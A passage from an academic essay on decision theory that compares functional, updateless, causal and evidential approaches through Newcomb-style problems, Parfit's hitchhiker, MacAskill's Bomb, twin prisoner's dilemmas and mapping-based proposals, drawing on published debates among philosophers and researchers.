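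An example that Gallow takes from Frank Jackson shows why the choice matters. Two people stand on top of a tall building with no net below. One warns the other, "If you jumped, you would die." The other answers, "I don't have a death wish. If I jumped, there would be a net." Both remarks seem true. The first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net, while the second holds fixed her own wish to live. But she would be foolish to treat her own remark as a reason to jump. Demski's robot makes this mistake when it goes right because the agents who go right live in generous worlds.

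Holding the past fixed can also lead to bad decisions, as Gallow shows with a bet adapted from Arif Ahmed. The agent is certain that the world is deterministic and that no miracles ever happen. She must take one of two bets:

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

She should surely take bet a, since she is certain that it will pay $10 and that bet b would pay only $1. But suppose she is a causal agent who accepts Lewis's view. If she takes bet a, she must believe that taking bet b would have required a miracle and so would have paid $11. If she takes bet b, she must believe that taking bet a would have required a miracle and so would have paid nothing. Either way, bet b looks $1 better. A similar bet on the initial conditions creates the same difficulty for a causal agent who accepts Dorr's view. Some philosophers reply that these are not genuine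 decisions, or that they are too far-fetched for our judgments about them to be reliable.

Gallow instead gives up the fourth claim. On this account, if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions would have been the same, but we may not infer that both would have been true together. This gives the right answer for each bet. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections, one of which concerns combined bets. An agent who follows Gallow's account should accept a deal that pays out if there is no miracle, and also a deal that pays out if the initial conditions are what she thinks they are, but she gets no advice about a single deal that combines the two. This seems a serious defect, since she shouldn't need a new theory to evaluate two good bets together.

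Imagining a different agent therefore replaces the problem of supposing a mathematical falsehood with one that causal theorists already have. This may be an improvement for an agent who is uncertain about her own code. But it can also lose an agent money, as in a version of the bet where a robot has read its code and knows that it is A. Bet a pays $10 if the code is A and nothing otherwise, while bet b pays $1 if the code is A and $11 otherwise.

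If the robot takes bet a, it must believe, by Taylor's rule, that taking bet b would have meant having different code and winning $11. If it takes bet b, it must believe that taking bet a would have meant having different code and winning nothing. Bet b looks better in both cases, so the robot takes it and wins $1. Darmani's rule doesn't help, because even the smallest edit to A produces different code. Yudkowsky and Soares might exclude the problem as unfair, since the payoffs depend on the robot's code as well as its behaviour. But the robot knew that its code was A and that bet a would pay $10. An FDT robot can keep that knowledge, suppose that A itself outputs "bet b", and see that it would win only $1.

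## Predictions about situations the agent will never face

So far, every replacement agent has faced the same situation as the agent who imagines her. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer sees what a one-boxer sees because the opaque box hides what the predictor did. But some predictors forecast what an agent would do in a situation that arises only if the forecast is favourable. An agent with an unfavourable forecast never reaches that situation, so imagining her in it means imagining a contradiction, even without supposing that d has a different output.

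### The hitchhiker and the open box

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to town, on condition that she withdraws $1,000 on arrival and hands it over. Nobody can make her pay once she is there, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000, so the possible outcomes are:

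- the driver takes her and she pays: −$1,000
- the driver takes her and she doesn't pay: $0
- the driver leaves her: −$1,000,000

Once she reaches the cash machine, she is safe whether or not she pays. A causal agent therefore keeps her money. So does an evidential agent, because she already knows that she has survived and paying would only tell her that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. If the driver misjudges one person in a hundred, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while those who would refuse lose $990,000.

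The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The agent can see into both boxes. One holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if it predicts that she will take only that box when she sees it full. In both problems, someone gives a benefit worth $1,000,000 to people who will later give up $1,000. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

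Now make the driver perfect, and let the agent imagine a replacement who never pays:

1. The replacement would not pay in town.
2. The driver makes no mistakes, and so forecasts this.
3. The driver takes only people who will pay, and so leaves her in the desert.
4. If she is in town, then, she is not in town.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so "If she were in town, she would pay" and "If she were in town, she would keep the money" both come out true. But to make the forecast in step 2, the driver needs to know which one is right.

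This impossibility differs from the one Yudkowsky and Soares raised against FDT′. A person who never pays is possible, and we can grant that a perfect driver is too, but it is impossible for such a driver to bring such a person to town. In *A Short Note on UDT*, Chris Leong calls a situation like this conditionally consistent, because some agents can be in it and others can't. He calls the first group compatible with the situation and the second incompatible.

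### One mistake in ten thousand

An obvious remedy is to let the driver make occasional mistakes. Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes a driver who draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up any hitchhiker if the number is 1, and otherwise judges perfectly. If the number is 120, the driver leaves behind a hitchhiker who never pays. But the number could easily have been 1, so the claim that she would then have reached town and kept her money is an ordinary counterfactual about a random draw.

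The change hardly affects the payoffs. Someone who pays gets a lift every time and loses $1,000. Someone who never pays loses 0.9999 × $1,000,000 = $999,900 on average, instead of $1,000,000. So one might treat a perfect driver as a driver with a tiny error rate.

Leong objects that an agent may reasonably treat perfect and nearly perfect predictors differently. A blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how small a difference can matter. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only on a forecast that she will pay. An agent who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse gets it only when the blackmailer makes a mistake:

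- with no mistakes, refusing costs nothing
- with mistakes in 0.09% of cases, refusing costs $900 on average
- with mistakes in 0.11% of cases, refusing costs $1,100 on average

An FDT agent therefore refuses in the first two cases and pays in the third. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the last rate as 0.011%, which must be a mistake.) A fallible blackmailer can replace a perfect one only if its error rate stays below 0.1%, and the limit would be different in another problem.

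The remedy also changes the question, because it shows what the hitchhiker would do in town if she believed that drivers sometimes make mistakes. A perfect driver needs to know how she treats perfect drivers, and she might pay a perfect driver but cheat a fallible one, or the reverse.

### What the driver can ask instead

Leong considers a driver who asks only whether it would be coherent for the hitchhiker to be in town. If so, she must be someone who pays. But it is hard to say what about a particular hitchhiker makes her presence in town incoherent. The commitment "I will not pay in this impossible situation" seems empty. She also cannot have one plan for being in town when that is impossible and another for facing a full box when that is impossible, because all contradictory situations are logically equivalent.

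His solution is to separate a situation from the information that represents it. Nobody can put a person who never pays in town with a perfect driver. But one can give her decision procedure the observations that a person in town would have, and see what it outputs. Leong's formal version goes roughly as follows:

1. List the sequences of observations that the problem allows. In the hitchhiker problem, the agent is in the desert at the start, and later she is either in town or still in the desert.
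2. Give each sequence a number, say 1 for the start, 2 for the town and 3 for the desert at the end.
3. Treat a decision procedure as something that takes one of these numbers and returns an act.
4. If the agent could really be in the situation, what she would do there is what her procedure returns for its number.
5. If she couldn't, define what she "would do" there in the same way.

A procedure that had to build a consistent picture of the world from its observations might fail because no such picture exists. Using numbers as inputs avoids this problem, since receiving a 2 involves no contradiction. The procedure "never pay" returns "don't pay" when it receives a 2, and the driver leaves the agent who uses it in the desert. Her commitment now has a clear meaning because it describes how she would respond to certain observations, whether or not she ever has them.

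We can write transparent Newcomb as a program in the same way. The program T, like N, takes an agent's source code p:

1. Run p on the input "full" and record the output as the forecast.
2. Put $1,000,000 in the second box if the forecast is "one-box", and nothing if it is "two-box".
3. Run p on "full" or "empty", whichever is now true, and treat the output as the agent's choice.
4. Return the money in whatever she took.

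If p two-boxes on "full", the input in step 1 is false, because the box will be empty, but a program can still run on a false input. A commenter on Leong's *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* wrote a short program that does this, to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Leong accepted the program but asked why it represents the problem correctly. Taken literally, the problem puts the agent in front of a full box, and with a perfect predictor only one-boxers can be there. To give her a real choice, we have to read "she sees a full box" as "she, or a simulation of her, sees a full box". Leong had earlier proposed that the agent erase what she sees, but came to think it more natural to relax the assumption this way. He regards the new reading as a social convention about what counts as the same problem, and says mathematics can't establish it.

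### Choosing a whole policy

There are only two things the agent might see in transparent Newcomb, and two things she might do in response to each, so she has four policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Winnings, perfect predictor | Average winnings, 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | $0 | $10,010 |
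| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

With a perfect predictor, agents with the last two policies never see a full box. The way they would respond to one still costs them at least $999,000, because the predictor forecasts that response. The third policy belongs to the contrary agent for whom no announced forecast is accurate. The predictor can forecast her accurately here, because it forecasts only her response to a full box. She finds the box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing.

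The last column assumes that the predictor errs once in a hundred cases. The second policy's expected payoff is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. This is $10 more than the first policy's, which breaks the tie between them, because an agent who one-boxes on a full box will now occasionally find an empty one and can take the $1,000.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to choose from a table like this one. She compares policies using the probabilities she had before she looked into the boxes, picks the best, and does what it prescribes for whatever she sees. She never has to consider how a two-boxer in front of a full box would fare, because each policy already determines what an agent who follows it will see. *A Short Note on UDT* points out that this works because UDT's policies assign acts to inputs rather than to situations.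 Leong wrote the note because introductions to the theory rarely mention this.

FDT gives the same advice. An FDT agent who sees a full box supposes that d outputs "two-box" on the input "full", and imagines that she would probably have seen an empty box instead. An FDT′ agent can use the table without that supposition, because each of the four policies belongs to some possible agent. But she has to choose among the policies as though she hadn't yet looked.

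### Taking the agent out first

A commenter who debated these posts with Leong thought that he had given up on impossible situations too soon, and described another way to reason about them:

1. Search the description of the world for every place where the agent's decision procedure operates, including inside a predictor.
2. Remove the procedure from all of these places, leaving gaps.
3. Fill every gap with the same policy and work out what happens.
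4. Repeat for the other policies and choose the best.

The hitchhiker problem has one gap in the driver's reasoning and another at the cash machine. If "don't pay" fills both, the driver leaves the hitchhiker behind, and the hitchhiker never reaches the cash machine. No contradiction arises, because the description no longer contains an agent whose code might conflict with the policy. On this view, a perfect predictor is easy to handle because it is just another gap. The difficult part is finding the gaps, especially when a predictor has only a rough model of the agent.

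Leong agreed that this produces the right answer but asked what fact about a real hitchhiker makes "don't pay" her policy. It can't be anything she does in town, because she never gets there. In the comments on *A Short Note on UDT*, the other side argues that we must treat such situations as "real enough" to find the agent in them. Leong replied that this assumes an agent who can reason about contradictory situations, which many can't, whereas any program does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes. He seems to be right. Both methods produce the same table, but an agent's responses to inputs are facts about her that a driver could discover in the desert.

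### Can she tell that the input is false?

The driver still has to decide which input to use. Someone might pay if she arrives in the rain and keep her money if the sun is out. As Leong recognizes, if several sequences of observations lead to the same situation, we have to include their details in the problem, because they may change the prediction even if they seem irrelevant to the payoffs.

The agent may also realize that the input is false. If she knows that she never pays and that the driver predicts perfectly, she can work out that she isn't in town, and perhaps that she is only part of the driver's reasoning. The driver might then learn how she acts when she thinks she is being tested, rather than how she treats drivers. But if she receives exactly the same input in town, she will respond the same way there. A hitchhiker who pays in the driver's prediction because she thinks it is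 a test will get her lift, and once in town she will think that is a test too and pay.

But an agent who could reliably detect that she was in a simulation might one-box there and two-box in front of the real boxes, leaving with $1,001,000. In T, p would then receive one input in step 1 and another in step 3. The predictor would no longer be perfect, so a problem that stipulates a perfect predictor excludes such agents.

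If she can't distinguish them, Neal's causal reason to one-box, that she may be the simulation, applies here too, as *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem* suggests. Let s be the probability she gives to being the simulation, and suppose that she cares about what the real agent wins. If she is the simulation, one-boxing fills the box and gains the real agent at least $999,000. If she is real, two-boxing gains $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better if

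s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which holds whenever s is more than 0.001.

This argument requires a simulation that could be mistaken for the agent, but a predictor may not need one. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* notes that the predictor might instead rely on high-level reasoning about the agent. *notes on can you control the past*, by Nate Soares, describes a predictor called Omicron, who can't predict what a person will draw but can easily predict whether she will one-box. Omicron models how she decides a simple problem, but not experiences such as feeling the wind on her face. If she has such experiences, she can be sure that she isn't in Omicron's head, unless her decision procedure ignores everything but the bare problem.

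A predictor can do with even less. In an experiment on ordinary Newcomb's problem, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a predictor that reads the agent's policy directly. If the policy is to one-box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

With an accuracy of 0.99, the formula gives 0.99 for an agent who always one-boxes and 0.01 for one who never does. With an accuracy of 0.5, it gives 0.5 for every agent. The formula contains no simulated agent and no imagined situation. A predictor in transparent Newcomb could apply it to the part of the policy that covers a full box. So the input-output answer doesn't depend on simulation. But if the predictor doesn't use a simulation, an agent who sees $1,000,000 knows that it is there, and she needs some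 other reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### A bomb in plain sight

Many philosophers deny that she has one. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. In transparent Newcomb, this means taking both boxes.

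His own example, Bomb, has much higher stakes. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. The predictor made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and explained in a note that it had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

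MacAskill says that FDT tells her to take Left. If her algorithm output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left, and there would have been no bomb and no fee. In terms of policies, let L be the cost of burning to death in dollars, and suppose that the simulation saw the bomb and the note:

- if her response is to take Right, she loses almost exactly $100 on average
- if her response is to take Left, she loses L ÷ 10²⁴ on average

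The second figure is smaller unless L is more than $10²⁶. MacAskill considers the recommendation worse than anything CDT or EDT advises, because the agent knows when she chooses Left that it will kill her and gain her nothing.

A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that he doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The simulated agent then takes Left, so the real agent almost always finds Left empty. Once in a trillion trillion cases she finds a bomb and pays $100 to avoid it. Under this assumption, UDT gives the same advice as MacAskill.

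The comment adds that if the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't be sure that she is real. But unlike the causal agent who one-boxed on the chance of being a simulation, she may care only about herself. In that case she should take Right, because if she is simulated, the simulation will end whatever she does, and if she is real, Left will kill her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it values whole histories of the world and gives no special weight to the part the agent occupies.

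### Predictors as players in a game

The 2026 essay that proposed a pragmatic version of FDT explains Bomb by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. A straight predictor forecasts what will happen and changes nothing the agent can see before she chooses, as in ordinary Newcomb's problem. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what she would do in a scenario that may never occur. The drivers and predictors who create Leong's conditionally consistent situations are all counterfactual predictors.

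According to the essay, the note in Bomb can be informative only if the predictor is counterfactual. The agent will see the note, so a straight predictor has to write it before forecasting how she will respond. But the forecast determines whether there is a bomb, so a note written beforehand can't reveal whether there is one. A counterfactual predictor can first work out what she would do if she saw both the note and the bomb, and leave them only if she would take Right.

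The essay then argues that a counterfactual predictor is another player in a game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People reject very unequal offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. A proposer who thinks "if I'm greedy, they'll refuse" is making a counterfactual prediction.

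The essay recasts Bomb as a story about ransomware, in which a criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left with the bomb inside. Attacking a company that refuses takes time and brings unwelcome attention, so the criminal attacks only companies that seem likely to pay. A company known to refuse loses its data only in the one case in a trillion trillion when the criminal misjudges it. The essay presents this loss as the downside of a policy that protects the company the rest of the time.

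The analogy explains why a company would want such a policy, but the essay gives the criminal a reason to avoid companies that refuse, while MacAskill's predictor in Bomb has no stated motive and died long ago. Real companies also refuse partly because other criminals are watching, and nobody is left to watch the agent in Bomb. Game theorists disagree about whether a player should carry out a threat that has already failed when doing so would only cause harm. The essay concedes this and suggests that the word "rational" can't settle whether to judge the policy or the single unlucky case.

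In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski defends judging the policy. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to face it, and should judge them by how they do across that whole process. The description of Bomb mentions a predictor who might have put no bomb in Left, so those cases count too. MacAskill answers that earlier probabilities can't be the right standard, because someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski agrees, but replies that UDT also recommends hummus, since even by her earlier probabilities the best policy was to choose whichever she turned out to prefer.

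Demski's reply works because the value of the hummus sandwich doesn't depend on what the agent would have done if she had preferred avocado. In cases like this, choosing a policy in advance and choosing an act on the latest evidence lead to the same choice. They differ in transparent Newcomb, because what an agent would do on seeing a full box affects whether she sees one. So the reply shows that UDT doesn't ignore evidence in general, but not that she should ignore the $1,000 in front of her.

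Yudkowsky and Soares offer further arguments for leaving the $1,000 behind. Causal and evidential agents would both commit themselves to one-boxing if someone warned them in time. An evidential agent would also pay for a blindfold. If the predictor then forecast what she would do blindfolded, she would one-box and average $990,000, instead of the $11,000 she averages by looking and taking both boxes. It seems odd that a rational agent should pay up to $979,000 to avoid accurate information. But a critic can accept all this and still say that it is rational to buy the blindfold beforehand and also rational to take everything once she sees a full box. MacAskill similarly distinguishes the right act from the right sort of person to be.

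Another proposal from 2026 uses this distinction to reconcile FDT's defenders with their critics. It suggests that the defenders have been working on a theory of commitment and mistaking it for a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should bind herself to pay if she can. She can't foresee every such problem, so she should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to doing. When she reaches the cash machine, she pays because of this commitment, and can admit that paying gains her nothing. The proposal's recommendations match FDT's, including in Bomb, where she takes Left out of loyalty to her past self.

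This proposal suits an agent who wants to avoid impossible suppositions, since she could have made a different commitment. But she still needs to know how the driver would treat each commitment, so she needs Leong's inputs or something like them. The proposal also leaves open whether people can bind themselves so firmly, and it doesn't cover someone who never made the commitment and is already looking at the bomb. MacAskill's advice to pay the $100 seems right for her because she has no commitment to keep, but under FDT she should still take Left.

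## What happens to copies, similar agents and mathematical facts

A predictor's forecast changes with the agent's decision function because the predictor has examined her. An exact copy of the agent, deciding in another room, hasn't examined her, so when she imagines having a different decision function, it isn't obvious that she should imagine the copy having a different one too.

### One function in two rooms

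Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way. The agent's winnings are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. A causal agent defects because defecting gains her $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent knows that her twin shares her decision procedure, d, so she imagines both defecting when she supposes that d outputs "defect", and both cooperating when she supposes that it outputs "cooperate". She prefers the $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation to the $1,000 from mutual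 defection, so she cooperates, and so does her twin.

For an FDT′ agent, let f₁ now be a function that outputs "cooperate" and f₂ one that outputs "defect". Suppose first that she replaces only herself. The twin still has d, which outputs "cooperate" with some probability q:

- V(f₁) = $1,000,000q
- V(f₂) = $1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q) = $1,000,000q + $1,000

She copies f₂ and defects. Her twin does the same calculation and defects too, so q is 0 and they get $1,000 each. If she replaces the twin as well, f₁ earns $1,000,000 and f₂ earns $1,000, so she cooperates.

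Two people could both have f₂ without contradiction. A programmer could write this dilemma as a program that takes one piece of source code and runs it in both rooms, just as N runs one piece of code for the forecast and the choice. But a program that takes two pieces of code, one for each room, is just as consistent. The usual story of Newcomb's problem fits the first kind of program better, but the story of the twins may fit both equally well.

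### Why the twin would be different

When we imagine an agent with a different decision procedure, whether its copy also changes depends on how the two came to be alike. Suppose a factory loads the same program into two robots. If the factory had used a different program, both robots would have been different, and either robot can coherently imagine this. But if an engineer edits one of the robots after it leaves the factory, only that robot changes.

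Yudkowsky and Soares also consider humans and aliens who independently work out the same decision theory. No common source, such as a factory, produced both, so if a human had reasoned differently, the aliens would still have reasoned as they did.

FDT treats all these cases alike because every robot or alien with d depends on the same mathematical fact about what d outputs. Supposing that fact to be different changes all of them at once. For FDT′, "I have d" and "the alien has d" are separate facts, and either could have been false without the other. The impossible supposition therefore changes the other agents too, while imagining a different agent does not. Anna Salamon's "innards" agent, who sets her own circuitry, has the same problem. She defects because her circuitry has no effect on an alien's.

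Perhaps she could hold fixed the fact that the other player is her twin. If she had f₂ and the other player still reasoned as she does, the other player would have f₂ as well. But she also knows that the other player has d, so she can't imagine having f₂ while holding both facts fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly observe that an FDT agent doesn't discard the information that her twin is a twin, but to keep it she has to discard the information that her twin has d.

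In ordinary cases we choose between such facts by asking what explains the match. If a woman with an identical twin had been born with red hair, her twin would probably have had red hair too, because they have the same genes. But a stranger who merely happens to share the woman's actual hair colour would still have had that colour.

This test works for the robots but causes trouble in the smoking lesion problem, where the agent avoided a mistake by imagining changes to her function and its effects but not to its causes. A robot that follows the same rule imagines no change to the factory, and so none to the other robot, and it defects. If it does imagine a change to the factory's program, it needs a reason not to imagine a change to the lesion in the other problem. The obvious reason is that the other robot computes the same function and the lesion doesn't, but this is subjunctive dependence.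 An FDT′ agent who wants to cooperate with her copies and also smoke therefore seems to need FDT's central notion, even if she never supposes that d has a different output.

Some people find it natural to say that an agent controls her copies. A commenter on Schwarz's post cites a 1991 paper by the philosopher John Leslie, in which someone kills a bird with a stone and thereby ensures that their perfect clone kills one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation". Abram Demski, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. He suggests that the robot may find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers.

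Demski is probably right about what the robot would conclude from watching, since the copy would have cooperated every time the robot did. But the robot can't tell by watching whether the copy would follow any change in the robot or merely matches the robot as it is. An experiment could settle this. If someone installed f₂ in the robot and left the simulated copy alone, the copy would behave as before.

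Schwarz would rather have the agents cooperate for a different reason. He thinks defection is rational for selfish twins, but that a designer who wants agents to do well could make them care about each other. With equal concern for both, an agent adds up the two players' winnings:

- if the twin cooperates, cooperating yields $2,000,000 in total and defecting $1,001,000
- if the twin defects, cooperating yields $1,001,000 in total and defecting $2,000

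Cooperating is now better whatever the twin does, so the agent doesn't need to imagine a different twin. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* compares this to improving a chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The comparison is a little unfair, since Schwarz is describing how to build a successful agent and doesn't claim to have changed the answer for selfish ones. But his proposal does leave the original dilemma unchanged.

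### Twins with different roles

Even an agent who replaces every copy of herself may fail to cooperate if the copies receive different information. Suppose one twin learns that she is a guard and the other that she is an inmate, with the payoffs unchanged. A function can now have different outputs for the two roles, so there are four kinds of replacement:

| Outputs of the function | Guard wins | Inmate wins |
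|---|---|---|
| Both roles cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Guard defects, inmate cooperates | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Guard cooperates, inmate defects | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Both roles defect | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The guard likes the second row best and the inmate prefers the third, so both defect. Each has imagined a world in which the other cooperates, but because neither does, each wins $1,000.

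FDT has a similar problem if the agent imagines changing only one output at a time. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* illustrates this with another dilemma between a guard and an inmate. A function can consistently recommend one act to guards and another to inmates, so supposing a different output for guards gives the agent no reason to change the output for inmates. An agent who expected such a dilemma would therefore not want to act like an FDT agent.

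Both agents can avoid this outcome by choosing a policy as though they hadn't yet learned their roles. If each role is equally likely, the first row is worth $1,000,000, the two middle rows $500,500 each, and the last row $1,000, so the agent cooperates in either role. But she has to ignore what she knows about her role, much as she had to ignore the money she could see in transparent Newcomb.

### A father who faced the same choice

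The twins case suggests that replacing one agent's decision procedure should also replace it in everyone with the same function, but Schwarz's Procreation case suggests the opposite. In Procreation, an agent is deciding whether to have children. Having them would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably have had none, and she wouldn't exist.

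*Defending Functional Decision Theory* attaches numbers to the case. A life without children is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, a life with them $100,000, and no life nothing. Her chance of existing is 0.99 if FDT recommends having children and 0.01 if it doesn't. An FDT agent therefore calculates:

- having children: 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000
- remaining childless: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

So she has children and is miserable. But if she supposes only that she is a different agent, one who remains childless, her father is still an FDT follower who had a child. Remaining childless is then worth $1,000,000 and having children $100,000, so she has none.

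This case shows most clearly how supposing "I am a different agent" differs from supposing "FDT recommends something else". According to Schwarz, FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT in general recommends it, which involves more than the consequences of the agent's own dispositions. Most people would probably want the narrower supposition here, about the agent alone, because the father made his choice before she was born and she knows what he chose.

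*Defending Functional Decision Theory* objects that the case treats agents unequally, because the father follows FDT whatever theory his child follows. It proposes a variant, Procreation*, in which the father followed the child's "very decision procedure". *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* explains that FDT agents in this variant have fathers who followed FDT, and CDT agents have fathers who followed CDT. FDT agents are then born and miserable, while CDT agents almost certainly don't exist.

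In this variant, FDT′ gives FDT's answer if "my decision procedure" is read descriptively, so that replacing the child also replaces the father. On the fixed reading, the father keeps d when the child changes, and FDT′ recommends having no children. But an FDT′ agent who follows this advice has the same function as her father, so he would have followed it too, and she can expect to exist only because he made a mistake.

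Both versions have odder features. One commenter objects that the agent already exists, so she can hardly be choosing whether to exist. Another, commenting on Schwarz's post, asks why the father had children. He had the same reason as the agent only if his own father followed FDT, and so on back through the generations. The first person in the line had no such father and would have had no children, so no descendants would exist to face the problem. Schwarz replies that he never meant these predictions to be certain, which allows for an ancestor who acted out of character. The regress still makes it hard to say what it would mean for father and child to face exactly the same choice.

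### Two calculators

So far, it has been clear which agents have d, but in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He describes an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. The foreign one is identical except that it puts a minus sign in front of an answer where ours would have none, and leaves it out where ours would have one. For 2 + 2, it shows −4.

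If the minus sign means the same thing in the foreign country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But perhaps people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, in which case the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is right, because there are only two physical processes and several ways to interpret them.

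He concludes that an FDT agent should one-box if she interprets the predictor's simulation one way and two-box if she interprets it another, so the theory doesn't settle what she should do. He also concludes that if interpretation is so unconstrained, far too many things may be running her algorithm. Some part of the US economy, for example, might happen to have the right structure. When she supposed that her algorithm had a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

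An FDT′ agent can ignore most of this in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor's simulation prints "minus one-box" whenever the agent would one-box, and a machine fills the opaque box whenever it reads those words. The agent needs to know what the machine does with the printout, but not what "minus" means. If someone with f₂ had faced the problem instead, the printout would have been different and the box would have been empty.

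She has no such help with the twins, because the only reason to replace the other player is that both have the same function. If there is no fact about who has that function, whom to replace is also undetermined. A rule to replace every instance of d might then require her to replace part of the economy too.

*Defending Functional Decision Theory* answers that FDT is about functions, not algorithms, and that what a calculator computes can't depend on who is reading the display. The calculators compute different functions, but the foreign one needs the ordinary answer before it can reverse the sign, so both depend on a shared "subfunction". A commenter asks why we shouldn't say instead that our calculator works out −4 and then removes the minus sign. The inputs and outputs don't rule this out. Another reply seems better, namely that the direction doesn't matter because anyone who knows one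 display and the notation can work out the other.

Demski is more willing to grant the problem. He agrees that a good account of computation shouldn't imply that almost everything runs almost every algorithm, and he regards meeting this requirement as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thinks we need one anyway because, for example, whether an organism suffers seems to him to depend on what it is computing. This argument won't persuade someone who rejects that view of the mind, and an agent can't use it today to work out which systems to treat as copies.

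The problem is worse for agents who are merely similar. Suppose another player's function agrees with d about the prisoner's dilemma but chooses tea where d chooses coffee. A rule that replaces only instances of d leaves this different function unchanged, so the FDT′ agent defects because of a difference that is irrelevant to the dilemma. She could instead replace the function of everyone who agrees with d about this one decision, but that would include a stranger who cooperates because a coin came up heads, even though the coin would have come up heads anyway.

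### Mappings in place of copies

A proposal from 2026, pragmatic FDT or p-FDT, tries to avoid these questions. Its author also made the comparison between Bomb and ransomware. A p-FDT agent doesn't ask whether another process runs the same algorithm. She asks whether she can find a workable translation between that process and her own, in four steps:

1. Work out the act that CDT recommends and its expected payoff. This is the baseline.
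2. Search the world for processes that she can probably map onto her own decision process.
3. For each mapping, find the best way to respond to her inputs, assuming that her response also sets the response of the other process. Allow for the chance that the mapping is false, in which case the world behaves as it does in the baseline.
4. If the best of these results beats the baseline, adopt it. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

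A mapping, φ, translates the agent's inputs and outputs into those of the other process. If the agent's process computes f, the other process computes φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹, which translates its input into the agent's terms, applies f, and translates the result back. For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and changes the sign of the outputs, so nobody has to decide what the minus sign means.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose that the agent gives probability m to the mapping between herself and her twin. In the baseline both defect, and she gets $1,000. If she cooperates, she gets $1,000,000 if the mapping is true and nothing if it is false:

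m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × $0

This beats the baseline whenever m is more than 0.001. So she can cooperate with someone who is only probably like her.

The mapping can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a low offer and have little else in common, and unrelated differences, such as a taste for tea, don't affect the match. The agent can look for mappings using methods that programmers and scientists already use. She can check whether two machines run the same code, or feed two processes many inputs and look for one on which they differ. If someone claims to predict choices, she can run randomised trials. A mapping onto the US economy would matter only if she could find it and gain by using it, and nobody has suggested how she could.

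The baseline has to be what would happen if both players followed CDT, whatever the agent actually expects. Suppose it were instead based on her actual expectations, and she expected her twin to cooperate with probability 0.9995, perhaps because she knows that p-FDT agents usually do. Defection would then be worth 0.9995 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,000,500 under CDT. This beats the $1,000,000 she would get from mutual cooperation, so she would defect even if she were certain of the mapping, and her twin would do the same.

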